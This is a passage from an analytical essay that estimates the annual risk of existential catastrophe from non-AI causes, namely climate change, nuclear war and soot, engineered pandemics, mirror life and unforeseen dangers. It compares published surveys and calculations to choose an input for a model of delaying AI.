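The survival record does not limit the risk of unrecoverable collapse, because early humans had no industrial civilisation to lose. If natural disasters caused permanent collapse ten times as often as extinction, the combined hazard could reach about 0.001% a year without contradicting the limit on extinction risk from the survival of *Homo*.

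Modern conditions could also make natural events more dangerous. A government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack, or air travel might spread a disease that would once have stayed local. But natural disease could carry a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 only if modern conditions had raised that risk at least 14-fold, or 870-fold if the *Homo* limit is right. Human activity would then account for nearly all of the risk.

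### Climate change

Few scholars have estimated the probability that climate change ends humanity's future. Ord puts it at 1 in 1,000 over the century. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction very low. Kemp and colleagues argue that the worst outcomes remain "dangerously unexplored" and that warming may make other threats worse.

Extreme heat is the most direct way climate change could kill everyone. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors cite the economist Martin Weitzman's rough suggestion, from 2009, of a 1% chance of 20°C of warming, which would make most of the planet too hot for people to survive. If taken as an estimate of existential risk, that 1% would be ten times Ord's figure.

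More recent climate science makes 20°C of warming look much less likely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, now considers it 95% likely that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by less than 5°C. Even at 5°C per doubling, warming would reach 20°C only after four doublings, or 16 times the pre-industrial concentration.

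Warming could go further if it set off a strong feedback. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a model in which low-lying clouds break up once greenhouse gases reach the equivalent of 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about three times today's carbon dioxide level. This adds another 8°C, although the modellers stress that large uncertainties remain. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* discusses tipping elements, parts of the climate system in which change sustains itself beyond a certain temperature. In the most recent assessment it cites, six of 16 such elements, including the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and tropical coral reefs, are highly likely to tip at 1.5–2°C of warming. Losing them would do great damage, but it would lead to an existential catastrophe only through a chain of further events, such as famines that lead to wars. The case for a high estimate depends on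 those events, and nobody has a tested model of them.

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a literature survey by Kareiva and Carranza, who found growing doubt that species loss threatens human existence. They argued that civilisation would survive unless something as unlikely as the loss of 90% of biodiversity occurred.

Ord's climate figure averages 0.001% a year. That is probably too high for a delay of a decade or two, because the extreme scenarios require much higher greenhouse gas concentrations than the atmosphere could reach in that time. Emissions during the delay would make later warming worse, but a superintelligence developed afterwards might be able to reverse it.

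### The chance of nuclear war

For a nuclear war to end humanity's future, several things would have to happen in turn. The fighting would grow into a full exchange, soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere and cool the planet, and harvests would fail worldwide. Then either everyone would die or the survivors would never rebuild. The yearly hazard is the chance of a war that year multiplied by the probability of each later step, given the ones before it.

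*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest survey of experts on the risk of nuclear catastrophe. In it, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public. The typical expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on the study's two surveys.

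The table below compares these results, converted to yearly rates, with earlier surveys that the study lists and with two other estimates. In January 2024, Metaculus members gave a 29% chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon in war before 2050. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on emergency food, cites two quantitative models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year.

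| Event | Who made the estimate | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | 79 security experts, 2005 | 2.2% |
| Nuclear detonation in war | Metaculus, 2024 | 1.3% |
| Nuclear weapon used in combat | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 0.68% |
| Full-scale nuclear war | Two quantitative models | about 1% |
| Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 50 security experts, 2015 | 0.45% |
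| At least 10 million deaths | 110 experts, 2024 | 0.25% |
| At least 10 million deaths | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 0.05% |

Estimates of the chance that at least one nuclear weapon is used differ by a factor of about three. They are close to the historical rate, which is one year of wartime use in about 80. Estimates for large wars differ by a factor of about 20, partly because they refer to wars of different sizes.

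Some of the difference is noise. The XPT's superforecasters estimated a yearly chance of about 0.06% that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people. Two years later, the superforecasters in the nuclear study gave only 0.05% for a war that killed 10 million or more. The second event includes the first, so it must be at least as likely. The groups and dates were different, but the comparison suggests that small differences between such medians mean little.

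The hazard also depends on political events. The median expert in the nuclear study put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. If the overall risk by 2045 is 5%, it would be about 10% with an invasion and 3.3% without one. The experts also thought a package of six policies, including a crisis communications network linking the leaders of nuclear-armed states, would halve the risk.

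### From the first detonation to a full exchange

Many nuclear wars would stop well short of a full exchange. Vasco Grilo's *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* cites Metaculus forecasts that, after a first fatal detonation, there would be a 39% chance of more than 100 detonations before 2050 and an 11% chance of more than 1,000. Grilo works as a contractor for a group that studies how to feed people after disasters, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

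The size of a full exchange is also uncertain. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, describes four scenarios for future modelling: a single detonation and wars with 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. The committee thought countries would more likely use about half their weapons and keep the rest in reserve than fire their whole arsenals, as some older studies assumed. The largest war in the best-known recent study of famine involves 4,400 weapons, more than twice as many as in the committee's largest scenario.

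### The dispute over soot

The altitude that soot reaches determines how much a war cools the planet. Rain usually washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within about a week. The stratosphere, which begins about 7 to 20 kilometres up depending on latitude, has almost no rain, so soot there can block sunlight for years.

Climate scientists including Alan Robock, Owen Toon and Lili Xia expect burning cities to send large amounts of soot into the upper atmosphere. In *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), Xia, Robock and colleagues modelled six nuclear wars that sent between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot there. According to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, the modelled wars between India and Pakistan produced 5 to 47 million tonnes, the one between the United States and Russia produced 150 million, and surface temperatures fell by 1°C to 16°C.

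A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reached a very different conclusion about the smallest of these wars, in which India and Pakistan each detonate fifty 15-kiloton weapons. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) simulated the fires instead of assuming an amount of soot at high altitude. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million in the earlier studies, but the vast majority never rose above weather systems, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the group placed 5 million tonnes directly in the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, the climate effects resembled those in the earlier studies. The studies therefore disagree mainly about fires and smoke, and much less about how the climate responds once soot reaches high altitude.

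Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, stopped too early, and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into clouds. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos group reported new runs with a range of fuel loads. It said its winds were slow enough for a firestorm, a fire so intense that it draws in air from all sides and drives a single powerful column of smoke upwards. It also said that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere would have risen during the simulated period. The group agreed that its simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that the concrete buildings of Indian and Pakistani cities make firestorms unlikely. It accepted that the objection about condensation needed more research.

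Later research supports Robock on that point. The National Academies report that, in recent simulations, heat from condensing water can raise a smoke plume by several kilometres, and that plumes in completely dry air stay much lower. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) studied the same war and found that the effect on climate depends on how intensely the cities burn. Smoke that rose only two to four kilometres had a negligible effect, while more intense fires put more soot high in the atmosphere and cooled the planet more.

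Evidence from real fires is mixed. The committee estimated that the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020 lifted about 28% of their smoke particles into the stratosphere, with an uncertainty of plus or minus 27 percentage points. The smoke behaved as if it contained about 2.5% black carbon, the component that absorbs sunlight most strongly and makes smoke rise. Some simulations of nuclear war have assumed pure black carbon, which rises faster and stays up longer, so they may overstate how long the cooling would last.

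Researchers are also improving estimates of how much fuel cities contain. Earlier work assumed 11 tonnes of burnable material for each person in the developed world. In *COMBUST*, Uhl, Cook and colleagues (2025), including Robock and Toon, mapped the burnable mass of American buildings, their contents and vehicles in squares 250 metres wide. The map should improve estimates for American cities, but it cannot settle the argument about concrete buildings in South Asia. Researchers still use simulations of 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot, for example in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026).

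By a rough calculation, the two sides of this dispute imply very different amounts of soot from the same war. Grilo derives about 32 tonnes of stratospheric soot per kiloton of explosive yield from the Los Alamos results, and about 2,150 tonnes, 68 times as much, from the work of Toon's group. For the committee's war of 2,000 warheads, with Grilo's averages of 35% aimed at cities and 121 kilotons each, the lower rate gives about 2.7 million tonnes of soot, less than in the mildest of Xia's six scenarios. The higher rate gives about 181 million tonnes, more than in the worst. Scaling up the Los Alamos study of a regional war is uncertain, because larger weapons would start different fires in different cities.

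The National Academies did no quantitative modelling of their own and did not choose between the two groups. They considered the climate models fairly reliable and found the largest gaps in knowledge in how cities burn and how societies respond. They concluded that these gaps prevent anyone from calculating precise outcomes for any particular war. The committee's assignment excluded radioactive fallout, so the review does not cover every way a nuclear war could kill people.

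### Famine

Xia's team estimated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would kill over 2 billion people, the figure quoted earlier, and that one between the United States and Russia would kill more than 5 billion. CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia* attributes about 360 million of the deaths in the larger war to direct effects and the rest to starvation. The estimates assume that international trade stops.

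Even the largest of these famines would be far from causing extinction. Grilo uses the same team's data to calculate how much food would remain if people shared it equally, ate the crops now grown for livestock and wasted nothing at home. With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be about 2,380 calories per person per day, enough for everyone. With 150 million tonnes, there would be only 1,080, enough to keep more than half the population alive if each person needs about 1,910. Countries would probably not share food equally, so many more people might starve in some places, while others would have more than they needed.

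Grilo interpolates between these figures and finds that the world would run short of food at about 84 million tonnes of soot. In a simulation that gives equal weight to the two soot estimates, the chance of crossing that threshold is 4.2%, given at least one detonation. The chance of a war with more than 1,000 detonations is 11%. If only wars of that size could cross the threshold, the chance that one would cause a worldwide food shortage would be about 38%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because smaller wars can also cause a shortage in the simulation.

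### Whether survivors would recover

Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the aftermath of civilisational collapse in a 2020 essay, thinks a collapse would be unlikely to lead directly to extinction. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she says a catastrophe would affect some regions much less than others, so people would probably survive in several places. She also says as few as 300 survivors might eventually be able to restore the population.

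People might survive a nuclear war in places such as New Zealand. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, a study of food supplies in one of the country's cities, uses estimates from Xia's team of how nuclear winter would affect New Zealand's crops. In the lower of its two estimates, yields are still 39% of normal. To kill everyone, a war would have to starve people in places like this as well as in the countries that fought it.

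These arguments concern extinction, but λ also includes unrecoverable collapse. Three hundred people might repopulate a region without their descendants ever rebuilding an industrial civilisation. Rodriguez did not estimate the chance of permanent technological stagnation, and called the work a first step. Survivors might also face a second disaster, such as a pandemic, with no functioning government or hospitals. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but says it would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

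Grilo is far more confident that humanity would survive, and puts the chance of extinction at one in a million even if the world could not grow enough food. Multiplying this by the yearly chance of a detonation and the chance of a food shortage gives

1.31% × 4.22% × 0.000001 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one in 1.8 billion a year. Grilo then combines this with a much lower estimate of 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, based on combatant deaths in past wars, by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The result is the figure of about six in a trillion quoted earlier.

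The geometric mean is a questionable choice. If the two estimates are equally credible, the overall probability of extinction is their ordinary average, about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 47 times higher than the geometric mean. The evidence from past wars is also of limited relevance, because hardly any involved nuclear weapons and none significantly reduced sunlight. Grilo argues that the historical data do include deaths from disease and hunger, and so reflect some of the indirect effects of war.

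The one-in-a-million assumption matters even more. Grilo notes that, by one estimate, the most destructive first strike any country could launch would destroy an area about 70% the size of Portugal, or 3.4% of the world's urban land. This makes it look implausible that a strike would directly destroy civilisation everywhere, but it has little bearing on cooling or the collapse of trade. Grilo acknowledges that a nuclear war might cause a collapse that leads to extinction much later, but guesses that full recovery would be extremely likely. A reader could accept a one-in-a-million probability of extinction and still think a permanent collapse much more likely.

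### Multiplying the chain with low and high values

The table below multiplies the low values for each step in the chain together, then does the same for the high values. It treats soot, cooling and famine as one step because Grilo's threshold is the amount of soot that would cause a worldwide food shortage.

| Step | Low value | High value | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon used, per year | 0.68% (experts, 1997) | 2.2% (experts, 2005) | 3 |
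| Growth into a full exchange | 11% (Metaculus) | 45% (see below) | 4 |
| Enough soot for a worldwide food shortage | 38% (Grilo) | 100% (Xia and colleagues) | 3 |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 0.0001% (Grilo) | 2% (Ord) | 20,000 |
| **Existential catastrophe, per year** | **about 1 in 3.5 billion** | **about 1 in 5,000** | **700,000** |

The 45% is the value that makes the first two high entries multiply to 1% a year, the rate of full-scale war in the two quantitative models. The 100% reflects the assumption by Xia's team that a full exchange would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. A reader almost certain that the Los Alamos group was right might replace Grilo's 38% with 1%, which would lower the smaller product by another factor of 38.

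The first three steps together account for a factor of about 35, and the last for 20,000. Part of that last gap arises because Grilo's value covers only extinction, while Ord's also covers unrecoverable collapse. The gap does not come from the chance of war. Ord's 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the century averages about 0.05% a year, and the first two terms of Grilo's calculation give almost the same yearly chance of a war that leaves the world short of food. Replacing Grilo's one in a million with Ord's 2% would raise the yearly risk to about 0.001%, the same as Ord's estimate.

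Multiplying the high values gives 0.02% a year, or about 2% over a century, which is 20 times Ord's figure for nuclear war. No source supports all the high values, so this result is better treated as an upper limit than as anyone's estimate. In Binder's model, with AI risk starting at 10% and falling by 10% a year, a λ of 0.02% would give a best delay of about 39 years. Multiplying the low values gives less than one in a billion a year. At that level, nuclear war would matter less to a decision about delay than the lost time, even on the impersonal standard.

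## Engineered pandemics and technologies still to come

Most of the non-AI risk in the higher estimates comes from events that have never happened. In Ord's table, removing the entries for engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made dangers lowers λ from about 0.09% a year to about 0.003%.

Humanity's survival record tightly limits estimates of natural extinction risk, but it is much less informative about engineered pandemics because genetic engineering has existed for only about 50 years. The method that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for natural extinction gives an upper limit of 4.6% a year, the hazard at which humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving 50 years (exp(−50 × 0.046) ≈ 0.1). That limit is about 140 times Ord's average of 0.033% a year for engineered pandemics, so the record can't show whether Ord is right. It would also be a poor guide to later decades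 if the technology keeps improving.

Smaller events provide some evidence, but forecasters disagree about which ones to count. XPT teams usually estimated the historical rate of pathogens killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.1% to 0.5% a year. The most common figure was 0.3% to 0.35%, which several teams extrapolated to a 20–24% chance by 2100. Williams reports that most forecasts were lower, apparently because forecasters thought better medicine and public health had reduced the risk from natural disease. For bioweapons, teams disagreed about whether to include failed attempts and suspected attacks. Most counted only events that would have met the terms of the question, which gave a base rate of zero for most questions about bioweapon use.

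### Six estimates side by side

Williams compares the XPT results with four other estimates. One is from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, who used "infinite impact" to mean extinction or a collapse without recovery.

| Source | Estimate | Outcome | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 3.3% | Existential catastrophe | 2120 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 2.05% | Extinction | 2100 |
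| XPT biorisk experts, 2022 (7 people) | 1.01% | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2100 |
| Metaculus, 2021 | 0.17% | Population falls by more than 95% | 2100 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.012% | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2100 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 0.01% | Infinite impact | 2115 |

Ord's figure covers only engineered pandemics. The Oxford survey and XPT figures also include natural pandemics, which make up about 15% of the superforecasters' total but add very little to the other figures.

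The highest estimate is 330 times the lowest. Differences in outcome and end date explain only part of this gap, because the two XPT groups answered the same questions in the same year and their forecasts differed by a factor of 84. The Metaculus forecast is a sixth of the experts' forecast for near-total extinction, even though it covers a milder outcome that could leave 400 million people alive.

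Ord's non-AI total would fall from 9.0% to 6.7% if the experts' 1.01% replaced his 3.3%, and to 5.7% if the lowest estimate in the table did.

### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculations

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used three methods to estimate the risk of extinction from biological weapons and research, to judge whether reducing that risk was worth the money. They called their results initial guesses.

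"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" takes its highest figures from the 2008 Oxford survey, which asked directly about the probability of human extinction from engineered pandemics, although the paper describes the answers as subjective and unreliable.

Another calculation started with laboratory research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In a risk assessment, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in the United States would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon considered about as serious as accidents, then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result was a 0.016% to 0.8% yearly chance of a pandemic.

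They assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse. They described this number as "somewhat arbitrary", but it affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. It gives an upper result of 0.008% a century, whereas one in 100 would give 0.8%, close to the XPT experts' figure.

Their remaining calculation used records of past terrorism and war, in which the number of deaths roughly follows a power law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by a constant factor. For chemical and biological terrorism, that factor is about three, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then

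(5,000,000,000)^−0.5 ≈ 0.000014

They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on this scale would eventually lead to extinction, which gives 1.4 in a million a year. For war, the exponent is 0.41, so about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion. With a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons caused the deaths and a 10% chance of extinction afterwards, the yearly risk is

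0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0000005

or one in two million.

| Method | Chance per century |
|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05% (natural) to 2% (engineered) |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law, terrorism | 0.014% |
| Power law, war | 0.005% |

The survey's 2% is 12,500 times the lowest laboratory figure. Terrorism and war are separate causes, so a modeller who trusts the power law needs to add their risks together, which gives about 0.019% a century. This total is close to the superforecasters' forecast and about 170 times lower than Ord's.

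The power-law result depends on extrapolating far beyond any recorded attack. Raising the terrorism exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 would divide the estimate by nine, and lowering it to 0.4 would multiply it by nine. The formula also assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but by the paper's count, only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 caused deaths. Counting only deadly attacks would cut the terrorism estimate by a factor of about 40.

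The calculations may also be too low because they rely on historical data, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect most of the danger to come from future technology that makes advanced weapons much easier to build. They left this out because any number for it would be more contentious. They also chose conservative figures to show that prevention was worthwhile even if the risk was small. A modeller who uses the two calculated results as best guesses for λ would be using them for a purpose Millett and Snyder-Beattie did not intend.

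### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad criticised these calculations in an earlier post in his series. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* repeats two of his conclusions, that most of the results are orders of magnitude below the 1% to 3.3% estimates he attributes to leading effective altruists, and that even the lower numbers have little credible support.

Thorstad then argues that each part of Ord's evidence for the one in 30 supports a much milder conclusion. Ord's list of laboratory escapes shows that even the most secure facilities may be inadequate for pathogens as dangerous as the 1918 influenza, but influenza on that scale would not end humanity's future. The risk assessment that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used was about a thousand pages long, and the worst case it modelled was 80 million deaths. The Soviet Union employed some 9,000 scientists on biological weapons, but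 an expert Thorstad cites concluded that the programme never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of even a battle. Ord suggests that states might develop far worse pathogens as a deterrent, but Thorstad replies that they already have nuclear weapons, which are easier to aim.

The two sides also disagree about whether the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity. Ord says it did, as do Millett and Snyder-Beattie, but Thorstad says the research record shows it did not. If he is right, the best-known example of a capable group with that aim is mistaken. Any group that did want to destroy humanity would still need the means to do it.

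In the comments on *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Steven Byrnes objected that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that we don't yet have data from 2085. The same objection applies to evidence from the Soviet programme, which used the science of its time. Vasco Grilo agreed in part but thought present trends could still provide evidence, such as whether laboratory accidents have become more common as DNA sequencing has become cheaper. He added that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so better technology doesn't necessarily mean higher risk.

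Other commenters challenged Thorstad's statement, which he had called uncontroversial, that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate. One found that the evidence for it in an earlier post consisted of two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts. Another, JWS, noted that Thorstad had reported that the superforecasters' median fell from 0.1% to 0.01% during the XPT, but not that the experts' median rose from 0.7% to 1%. JWS also thought the gap between the experts' 1% and Ord's 3.3% was too small to count as deep scepticism. Grilo pointed out that the XPT experts may not be typical of their field, so neither side has a good measure of expert opinion.

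One specialist, Peeter Laas, supported Thorstad. Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology and spent 13 years on a European government's biotechnology advisory board, did not think the risk by 2100 would come close to 1% unless defensive research itself spread dangerous agents and facilities. Laas expected an attack by a lone individual to remain a regional incident at most. Jeff Kaufman replied that this overlooks contagion.

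Thorstad argues persuasively that Ord's reasoning does not lead to one in 30 in particular. But this is not evidence that the risk is very low, and a delay model needs some value. The choice depends largely on one's starting estimate. Thorstad expects the risk of most events to be tiny until someone makes a detailed case otherwise, while Ord starts from an overall impression and adjusts it. Both stay close to their starting estimates because there is so little evidence to change them.

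### What the XPT groups agreed on

The XPT also included questions about specific ways a biological disaster might begin, including laboratory leaks and the use of bioweapons by states or other groups. Experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar forecasts on these questions. The experts expected fewer international public health emergencies than the superforecasters did, but thought extinction from pathogens was 84 times as likely.

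Williams suggests that one or both groups may have failed to connect their overall estimates to their forecasts for particular routes, or that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as the deliberate release by an AI mentioned earlier, and might not have counted an AI as a "non-state actor". If an AI release explained the whole gap, the experts' non-AI figure would fall from about 1% to roughly the superforecasters' 0.012%.

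A third possible explanation is that the groups disagree about whether a biological attack could grow until it killed nearly everyone. The bioweapons questions covered attacks that killed at least 1,000 or 100,000 people, so two forecasters could give the same answers and still disagree about this. Such a disagreement would also explain why the groups differed far more about extinction than about catastrophe. If so, more data on small attacks or leaks would do little to bring the totals together.

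In their written arguments, the forecasters often discussed motive. Some asked why a government would spend heavily on a weapon it could not aim when it already had bombs and bullets. Others answered that a state without nuclear weapons might want a deterrent, or that a group might want to kill indiscriminately. The forecasters also disagreed about how hard it would be to make a sufficiently dangerous pathogen.

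Every group in the XPT thought pathogens less likely than nuclear weapons or AI to cause extinction. Ord instead ranks engineered pandemics above nuclear war, with 33 times the existential risk. A modeller who switches from Ord's figures to the XPT's therefore gets nuclear war as the main non-AI risk instead of engineered pandemics, as well as a lower total.

### Mirror life

All six estimates in the table are older than the main public warning about mirror life, which is hypothetical life made of mirror-image molecules. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but known organisms mostly use only one form of each, such as right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Chemists already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs, but no one has made a mirror organism.

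In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. As quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, they could not "rule out a scenario" in which mirror bacteria spread through many ecosystems and caused lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans. According to slides from the National Academies, the researchers recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria given current knowledge, but that work on mirror molecules for medicine continue.

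Some of the researchers had worked towards mirror life before they changed their minds. In The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they say they don't believe anyone is now actively trying to create mirror bacteria. But in March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to Science Focus.

Scientists have not agreed on how large the danger is. At a workshop in September 2025, participants differed on how mirror cells would fare in nature, and one concluded that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' summary of the discussions, lists basic open questions, such as whether mirror organisms could survive outside a laboratory and how immune systems would respond to them. One speaker, Nicholas Adams, said that natural barriers may limit progress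 towards a self-replicating mirror organism.

Policy researchers have concentrated on prevention. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) cites expert estimates that mirror life could become possible within the next few decades. It argues that governments have to act before the first organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards, and that the United States should work with China and other scientific powers. Governments had not set out any policy response by July 2026, according to *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that scientists may have a way to detect mirror life.

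Hardly anyone has put a probability on the danger from mirror biology. One exception is the essay *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, which puts it at about 10%. Its author, who is not a biologist, considered the risk effectively zero before reading the 2024 report and expects the estimate to change greatly.

That 10% is the chance that mirror bacteria, if someone made them, would pose a serious threat of global catastrophe, which people might survive. To include this risk in λ, a modeller also needs the chance that someone makes them and the chance that the result is existential. If each of those were also 10%, the product of all three would be 0.1% over the period used for the chance that someone makes them. For a century, that would equal Ord's figure for nuclear war. Both added inputs are illustrative, and nobody has published a careful estimate of either.

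The essay also argues that people mostly overestimate newly identified risks. But the fact that most new dangers come to nothing is no reason to lower an estimate that already takes it into account. Suppose a well-calibrated person gives a new danger a 10% chance of being real. If later research settles the question, there is a 90% chance that the estimate falls to zero and a 10% chance that it rises to 100%. The average of the later estimates is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 100% = 10%, the same as the original estimate.

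### Giving a number to unknown dangers

Mirror life illustrates why some estimates include a residual category for unforeseen or unnamed causes. A 2020 list of dangers could not have included an entry based on the 2024 warning, but a residual category could have covered the risk. Ord's table has two such entries, for unforeseen and other anthropogenic risks, which total 5.3 percentage points.

Ord reached his residual by judgement. The XPT provides only an indirect measure, the unexplained 0.53 percentage points in the superforecasters' total, which may come largely from combining medians. One could also estimate how often new dangers appear and how serious they tend to be. If one appeared every 20 years, with an average existential risk of 0.1%, five of them would add about 0.5% over a century. Both inputs are hypothetical, and the average risk is nearly as hard to estimate as the total.

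Lists of named dangers have both gained and lost entries. Molecular nanotechnology was the largest non-AI cause in the 2008 Oxford survey, but twelve years later Ord counted it among the other anthropogenic risks instead of listing it separately. Mirror life has since joined the list. The residual therefore has to allow for dangers nobody has thought of, and some of the named risks will probably shrink.

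*Critical Review of The Precipice* notes that people have often forecast the end of the world or of civilisation, with poor accuracy, and recommends caution about new claims. That record is a fair reason to doubt any specific alarm, but it is weaker evidence about the risk of extinction itself, because nobody would have been left to record a correct prediction.

Leaving the residual out of a calculation sets it to zero, which implies certainty that no unnamed danger exists. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that uncertainty about an extremely low estimate usually makes the true risk higher, because the estimate has much more room to be too low than too high. If a reader gives Ord's 5.3 percentage points for the two categories only a one-in-five chance of being right and otherwise assumes zero, the average is still about 1.1 percentage points, more than ten times Ord's figure for nuclear war.

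Estimates for these two categories, whose dangers are mostly unidentified, can have a large effect on a delay model. Setting both to zero lowers Ord's non-AI total to 3.7%, or about 0.037% a year. In Binder's model, with AI risk starting at 10% and falling by 10% of its level each year, this raises the best delay from about 24 years to about 33. Removing engineered pandemics as well raises it to about 58. If AI risk instead starts at 5% and falls by only 1% of its level each year, the two categories determine whether to delay at all. Ord's full total makes immediate deployment the best choice, while the total without them gives a best delay of about 34 years.

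A reader who accepts Ord's residual may still need a smaller one for λ. Like the XPT forecasts, his estimates include futures with advanced AI, which could help people invent dangerous things sooner. If most unforeseen dangers would come from inventions that depend on such AI, delaying AI would postpone those dangers too, and counting their full risk against delay would make it look worse than it is.

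## Turning a long-run probability into an annual hazard

A delay model needs an annual risk, but most published figures cover a century or the years up to 2100. Converting them takes a line of algebra. Deciding what to convert is harder, because the published figure may include risk from AI and the danger may be much greater in some decades than in others.

### The formula and the shortcut

With a constant hazard, the survival formula gives a cumulative probability of P = 1 − exp(−λT) over T years. Solving for λ gives

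λ = −ln(1 − P) / T

A common shortcut is to divide the probability by the number of years, P/T. Writing the logarithm as a series shows what the shortcut leaves out:

−ln(1 − P) = P + P²/2 + P³/3 + …

The shortcut keeps only the first term. It therefore gives too low a hazard, and for small probabilities the proportional error is about P/2.

| Published figure | Shortcut, per year | Exact formula, per year | Shortcut too low by |
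|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in 100 years | 0.0100% | 0.0101% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 6 in 100 years (Ord, all causes) | 0.167% | 0.182% | 9% |
| 30% in 500 years (Leslie) | 0.060% | 0.071% | 16% |
| 50% in 97 years (Rees) | 0.52% | 0.71% | 28% |

Dividing a long-run probability by the number of years greatly understates the annual hazard when few people survive. *Cost-effectiveness assessment of liquid biopsy for early detection of lung cancer* applies the exact formula to patients with advanced lung cancer, only 3.9% of whom live five years. Dividing their 96.1% chance of dying within five years by five gives 19% a year, but at that rate about a third would still be alive after five years. The exact formula gives 48% a year.

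Estimates of non-AI existential risk are much lower than that. Even for the 14% implied by the 2008 Oxford survey, the shortcut gives an annual hazard only about 7% too low, an error much smaller than the disagreements between sources.

Using the wrong number of years can cause a larger error. MacAskill's 1% estimate is for the 21st century, which had about 80 years left when he gave it. Spreading it over 100 years makes the annual hazard a fifth too low.

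Converting estimates to annual rates also makes them look more comparable than they are. The yearly rates for total risk in Aird's database have a mean of 0.22% and a median of 0.19%. Neither is a good value for λ, because most of the underlying estimates include AI. The mean also depends heavily on Rees's 50% estimate, which is about setbacks to civilisation, and falls to 0.15% without it.

### Taking AI out of a total

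A modeller can take the 10% for AI out of Ord's one in six in three ways.

Subtracting the 10% to get 6.7% is correct if the 10% means the chance that AI destroys humanity's future before anything else does. The 6.7% is then the chance that something else does so first.

If AI and the other dangers are independent, humanity's overall chance of surviving the century is its chance of surviving AI multiplied by its chance of surviving everything else. Dividing the overall chance, 5/6, by the chance of surviving AI, 0.9, therefore gives a 92.6% chance of surviving everything else, or a non-AI risk of 7.4%. This figure is closer to what a delay model needs, because it describes a world in which AI cannot cause a catastrophe.

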